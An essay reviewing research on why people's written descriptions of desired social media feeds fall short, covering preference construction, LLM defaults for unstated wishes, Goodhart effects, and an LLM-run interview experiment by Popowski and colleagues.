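In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated strawberry jams that experts had also rated. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others gave reasons for their choice of major. The ratings of the students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, compared with 0.11 for the students who had. These figures come from *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

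In the second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons may lead people to base their choice on the wrong criteria, whereas rating everything makes the options seem more alike. The second effect is a concern for anyone planning to replace the empty text box with a long questionnaire.

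A follow-up, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), explains how reasons can mislead. For example, someone likes a Monet on sight, but when asked why, they find it easiest to talk about the dull haystack and a few colours they don't care for, and they end up liking the painting less. A person describing their sense of humour could similarly ask for "clever wordplay" because it is easy to name, when they laugh mostly at timing.

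Agreement with experts is a strange test of taste, as Wilson and colleagues concede, because preferring a jam that experts dislike harms nobody. Their own study therefore measured people's later satisfaction. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and then everyone chose one to take home. In the control group, 95% took a painting, against 64% of those who had given reasons. An experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone about three and a half weeks later. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied on a combined measure that included whether the poster was on the wall and the lowest price they would accept for it. They scored 0.26 standard units below average, and the control group scored 0.26 above.

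Wilson and colleagues conclude that the women regretted their choice once their usual way of judging pictures returned. The data only partly support this, because even among women who chose a painting, those who had given reasons were somewhat less satisfied. The switch to cat posters may therefore not be the whole explanation.

Newell and Shanks also note that most students in the jam experiment tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to settle anything. There seems to be no published direct replication of the experiment, successful or failed. A related and bolder claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, has done poorly in tests. In an experiment with almost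 400 people, about 60% picked the best option either way. This is evidence against the popular lesson that thinking is bad for decisions, but the experiment didn't directly test the effect of giving reasons.

The studies that test it suggest the effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that reasoning explicitly worsened judgments on an intuitive task and improved them on an analytic one. A 2017 paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found neither effect, though justification lowered people's confidence. That paper studied the accuracy of judgments rather than taste, where the harm is more plausible.

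Most feed descriptions mix both kinds of task. Asking someone why they want posts from within 30 miles will probably sharpen the rule, but asking why they find a post funny may produce a rule that sounds right and selects the wrong posts, and people may not notice. Sieck (1999) cites an experiment in which people who analysed their reasons predicted their own behaviour less accurately and with more confidence. In research on choice blindness, experimenters ask people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swap them, and ask for the reasons behind the choice. Many people then explain why they prefer the face they turned down. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared these explanations with explanations of genuine choices and found very few differences. So when someone fluently explains why they like something, that is weak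 evidence that the explanation is true.

### Preferences that form along the way

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a preference until they are asked about it, and construct one while answering. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne developed the idea for consumer choice in 1998. People have limited attention and can't keep an opinion on everything a shop might sell. They form one when they need it, using whatever shortcut suits the task, and different shortcuts can lead to different answers.

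In classic gambling experiments, researchers offer people two bets of similar value, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but ask a higher price to sell the second. These answers contradict each other, so they can't both come from a single ranking. Typing a description and scrolling through posts differ at least as much as choosing and pricing do, so they might well yield different preferences, and neither would have a better claim to be the one the person already had.

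Something similar happens when people sort examples into categories to train software. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) used the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes as they label examples of it. The slides for a talk on this work, *better machine learning through data*, report that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time on average. Six of the nine switched labels in one direction more often than carelessness alone would explain, since careless switches should be about as common in either direction. Amershi (2016) reported that people labelled more consistently with a tool that let them set examples aside in groups.

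People also revise criteria they have already written down. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, nine software practitioners wrote criteria for judging how well an LLM picked out well-known people, companies and other named things from 100 tweets. They graded its answers with a thumbs up or down, and five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and described a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade the answers but had to grade answers to find out their criteria.

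The practitioners' criteria changed in different ways. Some practitioners added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad answer, and they may already have had that preference but failed to recall it. One had never considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". This practitioner seems to have still been forming a preference. Two others first required every item to be a proper noun, but after seeing that the LLM often failed to meet this rule, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. They may have come to think the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the LLM produced.

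*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about how far such changes are genuine and how far they are reactions to particular outputs. The paper treats this as a greater worry for experts, who start from established knowledge, than for lay users, who may need to see outputs before they know what suits them. Feed users are nearly always lay users in this sense. But someone who has seen only mediocre posts could still come to accept them, and a description revised at that point would present this low standard as what they want.

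More time might not have stopped the drift. The practitioners had at most 40 minutes, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that even an hour or two of grading would have settled the practitioners' criteria, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs and new outputs would keep arriving. A feed also keeps showing new items, so its users' criteria may keep changing too.

### What a description can fall short of

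If people construct some of their preferences, they don't have a complete list in their heads to compare with the shorter one they write. Judging whether written preferences fall short of what people want then requires another standard.

On the strong reading of the evidence, people form a preference only when something prompts them, and the prompt helps determine what that preference is. Asking people about tone in an interview would then give them an opinion about tone, which they would use to judge the feed. They might like the resulting feed better, but nobody could say it was closer to what they had wanted all along. Designers would have to treat their questions as influences on taste and justify that influence.

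The evidence better fits the moderate reading, that people start with some settled aims and some lasting reactions and work out the rest when they see real posts. The experts gave four out of five pages the same label a month later, which is hard to explain if they were making up the category each time. The Bonsai user who disliked posts recommending tools was bothered by them before having a name for them. And people can be quite certain that they want news from northeast Ohio but have no view on whether a school play counts as news.

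Shifting judgments don't prove the strong reading anyway, because people with fixed tastes may still be discovering them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this mathematically. In their model, a person's enjoyment of something is the sum of their tastes for its attributes, plus a baseline and some random noise:

enjoyment = baseline + (amount of attribute 1 × taste for it) + (amount of attribute 2 × taste for it) + … + noise

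The tastes never change, but the person doesn't know them and has to estimate them from past experience, much as a statistician fits a regression. Leaving out the baseline and the noise, and using invented numbers, suppose a post is worth 2 points more to the woman in Ohio if it is local and 3 points less if its tone is alarmed. If every local post she has seen was alarmed, each was worth −1 to her. She can't tell which attribute is responsible, and may conclude she mildly dislikes local news. When she then sees a calm local post, it is worth +2 to her, and she changes her mind. An observer would think her preference had changed, but she had only learned what it was.

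Della Lena and colleagues show that correlated experience of this sort can produce the inconsistent judgments that psychologists attribute to constructed preferences. They also show that people learn fastest from things they experience separately, and that a platform can slow the learning by offering more of the combinations that are already popular. The model assumes that people have fixed tastes, so it can't show that they do. But it does mean that users may have learned something false about what they like from their past feed, and may write it into a description in good faith.

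A person's description of what they want can reasonably be checked against their own judgments of actual posts, provided those judgments stay the same when they are asked again later or in a different way. A stricter test would also require the person to endorse those judgments on reflection. If the judgments are stable and the description contradicts them, the description has missed a real preference, even if the person could never have put it into words. The person may not yet have a preference for the description to match if their judgments change each time they are asked.

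If a person gives the same verdict on 82% of posts in two sessions, as in the labelling experiment, a fixed description can at best match both verdicts on those posts and one of the two on the rest, or about 91% of all verdicts. A researcher who collected the verdicts only once would attribute the whole mismatch to the description, including the part that came from the person changing their mind.

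## How an incomplete description produces the wrong ranking

One participant in the interview study asked for "unbiased news" and "reliable, well-sourced stories" so they wouldn't have to worry about stories being fake. The request is clear and most people would agree with it, but it leaves out which country and subjects the news should cover, how long the posts should be and what tone they should take. Software that builds a feed from these words still has to choose some posts over others, and its choices settle all of those questions.

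### From a description to a rating

Popowski and colleagues' system first uses an LLM to turn the description into a short paragraph of broad topics that could be relevant. The paragraph includes neighbouring topics and leaves out all conditions. For the news description, it might list politics, business, science, health and world affairs. It omits the word "unbiased" at this stage because that isn't a topic.

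The LLM then compares posts with this paragraph, ten at a time. A post gets 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. A partial match gets 0.5 if it is closer to matching and 0.4 if it is closer to not matching. In the study, this filter ran on 10,000 Bluesky posts, and on 10,000 more if fewer than 100 had passed. The LLM then rates each post that passes against the full description, from 0.0 to 1.0 to one decimal place. Participants saw the 20 highest-rated posts.

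The researchers keep filtering and rating separate because a single prompt had let banned topics through. In a rating, strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. That suits a wish like "well-sourced", which a post can satisfy to varying degrees, but not a ban, which good sourcing shouldn't outweigh. The filter should keep a post when in doubt, because a post it wrongly drops never comes back, while one it wrongly keeps can still get a low rating.

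Omissions cause the most problems when the LLM rates posts. Suppose 300 posts pass the filter, and 70 of them report an event accurately and name a source. All 70 deserve the top rating based on the participant's words alone, but only 20 fit in the feed. The LLM will probably rate some of them above others according to its own assumptions about what makes a news post good. The description produced from the participant's interview shows how much the first one left the LLM to assume. Its criteria favored news that clearly affects the United States, told in two to four sentences with a link and a calm tone, and lowered the rating of posts that pile up statistics.

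### What models assume when the text leaves a question open

Models often guess unstated requirements correctly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, and checked whether the answers of three LLMs also met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was most common for format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and least common for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Many feed preferences also apply only in certain circumstances, like that of the woman in Ohio who wants to see car crashes in her feed only when they close a road.

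These guesses were also unstable. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across all the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A model update could therefore suddenly change the character of a feed even though its user hadn't edited the description.

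The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests with unstated conditions. For example, a model asked to delete old documents had to avoid destroying files that had no backup. The best model met every condition in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. These were hard cases, because the researchers discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for controlling devices, the success rate of the model Astra fell 36.3 percentage points, from about 81% with a standard template to about 45% with instructions that left details implicit.

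Better models will solve only part of this problem. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, a careful agent could discover the hidden condition, for instance by checking whether a backup existed. A ranker that has only one sentence from the user has nothing else to check. It can learn what most people who write that sentence want, but it can't identify the ones who want something else. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), which used simulated shoppers, all five models recommended products well when they received the shopper's full preferences at the start, so searching for products was not the main obstacle.

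Wrong guesses are hard to notice because the results can look good. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after reading an agent's answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information missing from the first. Limits of scope, such as a place or period, were missing in 45% of the 176, precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of information from standard test questions. The agents' reports met fewer of the original needs, but their citations were no less accurate. Most often, the agents gave no indication that anything was missing.

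In this study, losing the scope or the precise terms did more harm than losing preferences. The order of harm may well be different for feeds, because much of what makes a research report good is the same for every reader, whereas the quality of a feed depends almost entirely on its reader's preferences.

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, measured what LLMs favour when they rank social media posts with almost no guidance. In each of 5,400 trials, a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google chose ten posts from a random hundred from X, Bluesky or Reddit. The researchers scored every post for polarization from 0 to 1. With the bare instruction "Rank these posts", the chosen posts scored 0.21 higher on average than the pool. An instruction to find posts that would generate debate raised this difference only slightly, to 0.23, and a request for informative posts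 lowered it to 0.15. The models also chose more posts about news and social concerns, and fewer about daily life, relative to the pool. On X, left-leaning authors' share of the chosen posts was about nine percentage points higher than their share of the pool.

The polarization scores may partly measure whether a post is about the news. On each platform, the average score is close to the share of posts about news and social concerns: 0.45 and 44.6% on X, 0.80 and 77.5% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82.3% on Reddit. Some of the models' apparent preference for polarized posts may therefore be a preference for news over diaries. The trials also included no personal description, which would presumably have changed the choices. Even so, as Pagan and colleagues conclude, an instruction with no stated aim isn't a neutral baseline. A user who writes only "posts about my town" may get more disputes and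 fewer school concerts than they wanted.

### The cost of leaving something out

A simple model can show how much an omission might cost. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from real feeds. Let the value of a post to the user be

V = S + R

where S is how well the post satisfies the wishes the user wrote down and R is how well it satisfies the ones they left out. Suppose that S and R are jointly normal across the pool of posts (each follows a bell curve), with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. Suppose also that the ranker measures S perfectly and knows nothing about R.

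The feed shows the top slice of a large pool. Let k be the average ranking score of that slice, measured in standard deviations above the pool's average. The value of k is about 1.75 for the top 10% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%.

If the ranker sorts by S, the chosen posts average k on the written wishes. A post with a written score of S has, on average, an unwritten score of rS, so the chosen posts average rk on the unwritten wishes. Their average value is therefore (1 + r)k. If the ranker could sort by V instead, the chosen posts would average k√(2 + 2r), because √(2 + 2r) is the standard deviation of V. Dividing the first result by the second gives the share of the possible gain that the written description captures:

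(1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r) / 2)

When the written and unwritten wishes are unrelated (r = 0), the share is 71%. When posts that satisfy one tend to satisfy the other, less is lost, and the share is 87% at r = 0.5. This might happen to someone who asks for well-sourced posts and forgets to ask for polite ones. When the wishes conflict, more is lost, and the share is 59% at r = −0.3. The woman in Ohio could face this if she asks for local posts, forgets to ask for calm ones, and lives in an area where much of the local news is about crime and storms.

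A negative correlation has another consequence, which this table shows for r = −0.3. The figures are rounded averages for the chosen posts.

| Part of the pool shown | Written wishes (S) | Unwritten wishes (R) | Total value (V) | Total if ranked by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | −0.53 | 1.23 | 2.08 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −0.80 | 1.87 | 3.15 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | −1.01 | 2.36 | 3.98 |

The more selective the feed is, the worse its posts are in the respects the user forgot to mention. Feeds are very selective. Participants in the interview study saw 20 posts out of 10,000 or 20,000, which is 0.2% or 0.1%.

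The total value still rises down the table, so this user gains from stricter selection even as the feed becomes more alarming. That result depends on the assumption that written and unwritten wishes vary equally. If R instead has twice the standard deviation of S and r is −0.6, each extra point on the written wishes comes with an average loss of 1.2 points on the unwritten ones, so stricter selection makes the feed worse overall.

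LLMs guess at R, so the assumption that the ranker has no information about it is also too simple. A correct guess brings part of R into the ranking and recovers some of the loss. A default that goes against the user's taste, such as favouring heated posts for someone who wants calm, increases the loss.

The bell curve in the example above also affects the result. Researchers study this kind of problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) looks at the correlation between a measure and the true goal among only the top-scoring options, and shows that it depends greatly on how common extreme values are. In the example, this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection tightens, because the remaining posts have nearly the same S. Their average value keeps rising, though,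 and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) classes such cases as benign. When the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values more often than the goal does, pushing the measure higher can become useless or even harmful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). Spam could create such a gap in a feed. A post that repeats a town's name 20 times might get a perfect rating for being local and be worth nothing to anyone.

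### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more pessimistic result for a different setting. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase indefinitely. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine keeps changing the world until it can't improve that objective any further.

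Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which driving an omitted attribute to its minimum leaves the person badly off. First, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns are typically enough to satisfy this condition. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. When the first condition holds, for any level of utility, however low,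 there is a threshold such that if the omitted attribute can fall below it, full optimisation leaves the person at that level of utility or worse. This is true whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever method the machine uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use content recommendation as their example. The system's designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises at first and then falls below where it began.

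They propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the stated objective is a true gain. This is hard because the machine would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. If the machine doesn't waste resources, the person can name the J attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes use, let the machine make a limited improvement, and then choose again. Each step is sure to help as long as the machine doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. If the machine can also hold the unnamed attributes constant between updates, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

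### Fixed posts and creators who respond

The theorem's conditions don't hold for one person's feed drawn from a fixed inventory. The ranker can only choose among existing posts, so an omitted quality can't fall below its level in the worst available post. In the theorem, giving up an omitted attribute always frees resources for a stated one, but making a post more alarming doesn't make it more local. Whether the two attributes conflict depends on which posts exist, and the correlation r in the simpler model describes that relationship. The rating also stops at 1.0, so once enough posts reach that maximum, the ranker can't improve the feed's ratings any further.

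The feed has only 20 places, however, so each additional storm warning takes a place that could have gone to a school concert. If the description doesn't mention variety and storm warnings get the best ratings, all 20 places can go to the same storm. This is close to the result of the first theorem, with variety as the omitted attribute that falls to its minimum.

A feed's user is also in a good position to apply the second remedy, because they see the results at once, can rewrite the description, and can close the app at any time.

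More of the theorem applies once creators respond to the ranking. Creators have limited time and money, so if the ranking rewards only some qualities, they have a reason to neglect the rest. A private description used by one person affects too small an audience to have this effect, but a shared feed with tens of thousands of users might. So might thousands of separate short descriptions, if the same LLM fills their gaps in the same way.

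*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) gives a mathematical example of an algorithm that resembles a description specifying only a topic. The algorithm shows each viewer posts from their favourite category, regardless of quality. Creators get the same attention whether or not they make an effort, so they stop trying, quality collapses and viewers leave. A minimum quality standard partly solves this, because the more able creators then do just enough to meet it.

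*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can earn engagement through quality, which takes more effort, or through tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort and annoy users. In the model, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement from any fixed set of posts. But once creators adapt, users can be worse off than if the platform had recommended posts at random. Ranking by written descriptions would have the same problem if creators found easy ways to match the wording, such as linking to a weak source to make a post look well-sourced.

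Both results are theoretical. Immorlica and colleagues used Twitter data to test only the prediction that higher-quality posts also tend to contain more tricks, not the claim about random recommendation. Chen and colleagues' model also provides an argument against giving everyone exactly the feed they describe. Its most profitable algorithm sometimes shows people posts they don't want, because the extra attention encourages creators to make better posts for the viewers who do want them.

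### Asking for too much

Writing down every wish can also fail, because each added condition leaves fewer posts to show. Suppose 200 posts in the inventory are on topic, and the user sets six conditions that each pass 40% of posts independently of the others. The first condition leaves 80 posts and the second leaves 32. After the sixth, the expected number is 200 × 0.4⁶, or about 0.8 of a post, and there is a 44% chance that nothing is left. Filling a feed of 20 would take almost 4,900 posts on the topic.

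Each condition is reasonable, but the user can't see how few posts meet all of them. Multiplying the shares of posts that meet each condition can give too low or too high an estimate, because real conditions aren't independent. Posts that link to a source are probably more likely to be factual, so a user who asks for both loses fewer posts than this estimate implies. The estimate is too high for posts that are both very brief and rich in background, since few posts are both.

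Treating the conditions as preferences instead of requirements leaves many more posts to show. With the same numbers, about 36 of the 200 posts would meet at least four of the six conditions, which is more than enough for a feed. The interview system of Popowski and colleagues takes a similar approach. In its descriptions, the best posts are rated 0.8 to 1.0, and posts that meet the essential requirements but miss some other preferences are rated 0.5 to 0.7. A few participants still got blank feeds.

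Softer conditions create another problem, because minor wishes can together outweigh the main one. Suppose a rating is the plain average of seven wishes: the topic and the six conditions. An off-topic post that meets all six conditions gets 0.86, while an on-topic post that meets only three gets 0.57. The filter should remove the first post, but it may not, because it deliberately lets neighbouring topics through. Some participants did complain that their more detailed feeds were repetitive or contained irrelevant posts.

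A long description is also harder for the model to follow. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, LLMs met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. The researchers then used software to search for the best set of requirements to state, leaving out those that the model met anyway or that distracted it. The resulting prompts were over 40% shorter and worked slightly better. The same approach would suit a feed description. Asking for clear, readable posts adds little, since a model will probably favour them anyway. It is more useful to include details the model can't infer, such as a place name or an unusual dislike.

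### Wishes about the feed as a whole

Some preferences can't be expressed as ratings of single posts, however well the user words them. Suppose the woman in Ohio has room for two posts and can choose from two about a storm, A1 and A2, and two about local events, B1 and B2. She prefers any mixed pair to two posts on the same subject. Suppose also that each post has a fixed score and the value of a pair is the sum of its scores. She prefers A1 with B1 to A1 with A2, so B1 must score higher than A2. But she also prefers A2 with B2 to B1 with B2, so A2 must score higher than B1, which is a contradiction. A system that rates posts separately may still give her a mixed pair by luck, but no set of scores can represent what she wants.

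The same goes for a request that a third of the feed be good news, that no author appear twice, or that politics take up one post in ten. In each case, a post's value depends on what else is in the feed. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that their system couldn't pursue such goals. They instructed the interviewer to ask only about qualities of individual posts, so participants had little encouragement to mention balance.

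This blind spot is built into the multinomial logit, a standard model of how people choose from a list. It gives every item a score and makes the chance of choosing an item proportional to e raised to that score. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026) explains that the best list under this model is always the one with the highest-scoring items, and that adding variety almost always makes the list worse. The model assumes that the odds between two items don't depend on what else is on offer. It therefore predicts that a second report of a flood will take readers from the first report and from a concert notice in equal proportion, when in reality it takes them mostly from the first report.

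Large platforms have long worked around the problem with extra rules. LinkedIn rated feed posts one at a time, then applied separate rules to prevent, for example, too many updates from the same people. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) reports that the number of daily users fell by 0.18% when LinkedIn's engineers removed all of these rules as a test. The effect is small, but the test changed only which posts appeared together and in what order.

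Newer systems can consider the list as a whole. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a model that adds items one by one, taking account of those already in the list. Its lists had more varied categories and less repetition than lists sorted by any of four item scores. They were about as varied as the lists the existing production system had shown, but did worse on estimated fatigue and the discovery of new things until the engineers made further adjustments. The tests used computed measures, not people's reactions.

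A written feed could also use this method. After rating the posts one by one, the system could show an LLM the 100 highest-rated posts together with the user's description and ask it to choose 20 that work well as a set. The LLM could then follow the user's wishes about balance. But the user would have to remember to write those wishes down, and if they didn't, the LLM would have to guess how much variety they wanted.

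## Asking people questions before building the feed

A system can make up for a short description by asking the user a few questions before choosing any posts. Librarians have long done this in reference interviews, where they treat a reader's opening request as provisional. Popowski and colleagues adapted the reference interview for feeds, with an LLM asking the questions. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether questions can narrow the articulation gap.

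### What librarians learned to ask

Taylor based his account of the reference interview on taped conversations with librarians at companies and research organisations. His 1967 report gives examples of opening requests that had little to do with what the reader needed. One person wanted an address from a directory, and the request turned into a search for information on moulds. Another asked whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up looking for material on rat repellents.

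Most of the librarians considered it critical to find out why the reader wanted the information. Taylor noticed that people who can't define what they want can often say why they need it. One librarian added that readers tend to clarify the need while explaining it, and then ask a better question. Another had little faith in written requests because "you get no feedback with writing", which is also true of the empty text box in a feed control.

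Taylor recorded what librarians believed about their own work and did not measure whether readers left with better answers. The librarians also had two advantages over an LLM that interviews people about feeds. They knew their collections, so they could steer a request towards something the library held. They could also pause to run a quick search, then show the reader a few items to check that they had understood the request. Popowski and colleagues' interviewer draws on general knowledge of what people post on social media, but it has no access to the posts available for the feed, and the user sees no real posts until the interview is over.

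### From purpose to scoring guide

The interviewer, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, asks questions in three stages. The first covers the purpose of the feed: what the person hopes to get out of it, anything relevant about their situation, and how they want to feel while reading. A typical question is what job a single post should do for them. In the second stage, the interviewer asks which neighbouring subjects to include, which subtopics to favour and which subjects would spoil the feed. Someone who wants astronomy might rule out human biology. The last stage covers what makes a post good, such as its tone, framing and level of detail, and what would put the person off.

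Asking about purpose first is supposed to break users' habit of describing feeds by topic. It also helps the LLM choose examples for later questions.

The instructions to the interviewer aim to keep the conversation short. The interviewer should ask two or three questions per stage, one at a time, each about one thing and answerable in a sentence or two. It should suggest only kinds of posts that are common on X or Bluesky, and make clear that having no preference is fine. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. A separate prompt then has the LLM check whether it has learned what the stage requires. It moves on if it has, if the person wants to, or if the questions are becoming repetitive or too specific.

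Finally, the person can add anything the interviewer missed, and the LLM writes up the conversation as a scoring guide. The guide states the theme and purpose of the feed, describes the posts that deserve high, medium and low ratings, and lists posts to exclude and faults to penalise. The person can correct it before the system builds the feed. The 29-word description from the participant who asked for unbiased, well-sourced news became a guide of roughly 400 words.

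### Two sports fans

One participant asked for live scores, highlights, injury reports, trade rumours, analysis by sports journalists, and statistics and history about "different sports". The description was fairly detailed but didn't say which sports, and the feed built from it was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which sports or leagues the participant wanted, adding that "any major sports" was an acceptable answer. The participant named the NFL (American football), the NBA (basketball), MLB (baseball) and the UFC (mixed martial arts). They liked the second feed much more, and said they hadn't liked the first at all because of the soccer.

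They had marked their answer as "preferred", the middle of the three levels, but the scoring guide ruled out any post unrelated to those four leagues. The ban evidently suited them, and something they said later may have justified it. But another fan could give the same answer with the same rating and still want to see an Olympic final.

A second participant's whole description was "Sports", followed by the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some fan excitement. The participant answered "factual" and marked this as essential, so the guide excluded posts that offered only opinion, hype or banter. The participant found more exact information in the new feed and a lot of opinion in the old one. A description can be precise about its topic and still leave out what decides whether the person enjoys the posts.

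Popowski and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they show how an interview can help but not how often it does.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 400 people from two websites where people do tasks for pay. All lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and used X somewhat regularly. Each received $11 for about 40 minutes.

Each participant thought of three to five kinds of feed they might enjoy, chose one and described the posts they wanted to see in it. For this baseline description, the researchers told them little more than that the system couldn't handle very niche topics, posts from particular people, or images and video. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group was interviewed. The other read a paragraph of guidance and then wrote a second description. The guidance told them to consider the same subjects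 that the interviewer covers: what they would use the feed for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid. Comparing the two groups tests whether people need the interview or only a reminder of what to consider.

The system built one feed from each participant's baseline description and another from their second description or scoring guide. Participants saw the two side by side in random order. They rated the top 20 posts in each feed on a seven-point scale from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like", and then said which feed they preferred and why.

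The table shows these overall preferences and those from the researchers' smaller, earlier study, which used a previous version of the system. The published figures for written guidance in the main study add up to only 98%.

| Study and method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Main study, written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |
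| Earlier study, interview | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Earlier study, written guidance | 31% | 44% | 25% |

In the main study, the interview feed led the baseline by 19 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The feed built after written guidance led by only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

Ratings of individual posts followed the same pattern. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, compared with 50% in their baseline feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is roughly one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. The guided group's ratings did not differ reliably between feeds.

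Nobody saw an interview feed next to a feed built from guidance, so we can compare the two methods only by how much each group preferred its new feeds to its own baseline. When we take into account how strongly people felt, the interviewed group favoured its new feeds more than the guided group did (p = 0.028). If we count only which feed people preferred, the two groups' leads over baseline differ by 14 points. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a margin of error of about 16 points, so that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that an interview is better than no help, but weaker evidence that it is better than a paragraph of advice.

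### The answers or the format

The interview added new information, but it also changed the form of the text given to the rating model. A person's own description was only a few sentences, while the interview produced a long guide, written by an LLM for an LLM, that explained which posts should get 0.9 and which should get 0.6. Such a guide could improve the feed even if the person's answers added no new information, because it could separate posts that would tie for the top rating under a short description.

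Popowski and colleagues' appendix gives the prompts for the main study, and none of them is for turning handwritten descriptions into scoring guides like those made from the interviews. A fair control would have had an LLM do this for each baseline description without asking its author anything. The guide would then include the model's guesses about what the person wanted, and any remaining advantage for the interview would have to come from the person's answers.

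The earlier study, with 102 participants, came closer to this. In its rating prompt, the researchers instructed the LLM to put each text into a report of two or three paragraphs, if it wasn't already in that form, without adding anything. As the table shows, 40% then preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the baseline. This could mean that the format produced much of the interview feed's later success. But each group had only about 50 people, too few to distinguish this result from the main study's. The researchers also changed the interviewer's instructions and added the importance ratings before the main study.

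Other results from the earlier study suggest that the answers did matter. Participants approved of 67% of the posts in interview feeds, compared with 60% in baseline feeds, and disapproved of 13%, compared with 20%. These gains are about as large as those in the main study, even though all the texts had the same general form. Participants also compared pairs of posts drawn from their two feeds. Their choices matched the order in the interview feed 61% of the time, compared with 51% for guided descriptions and 48% for baseline descriptions. The answers also gave the system facts that a change of format could not, such as that a person lived in northeast Ohio.

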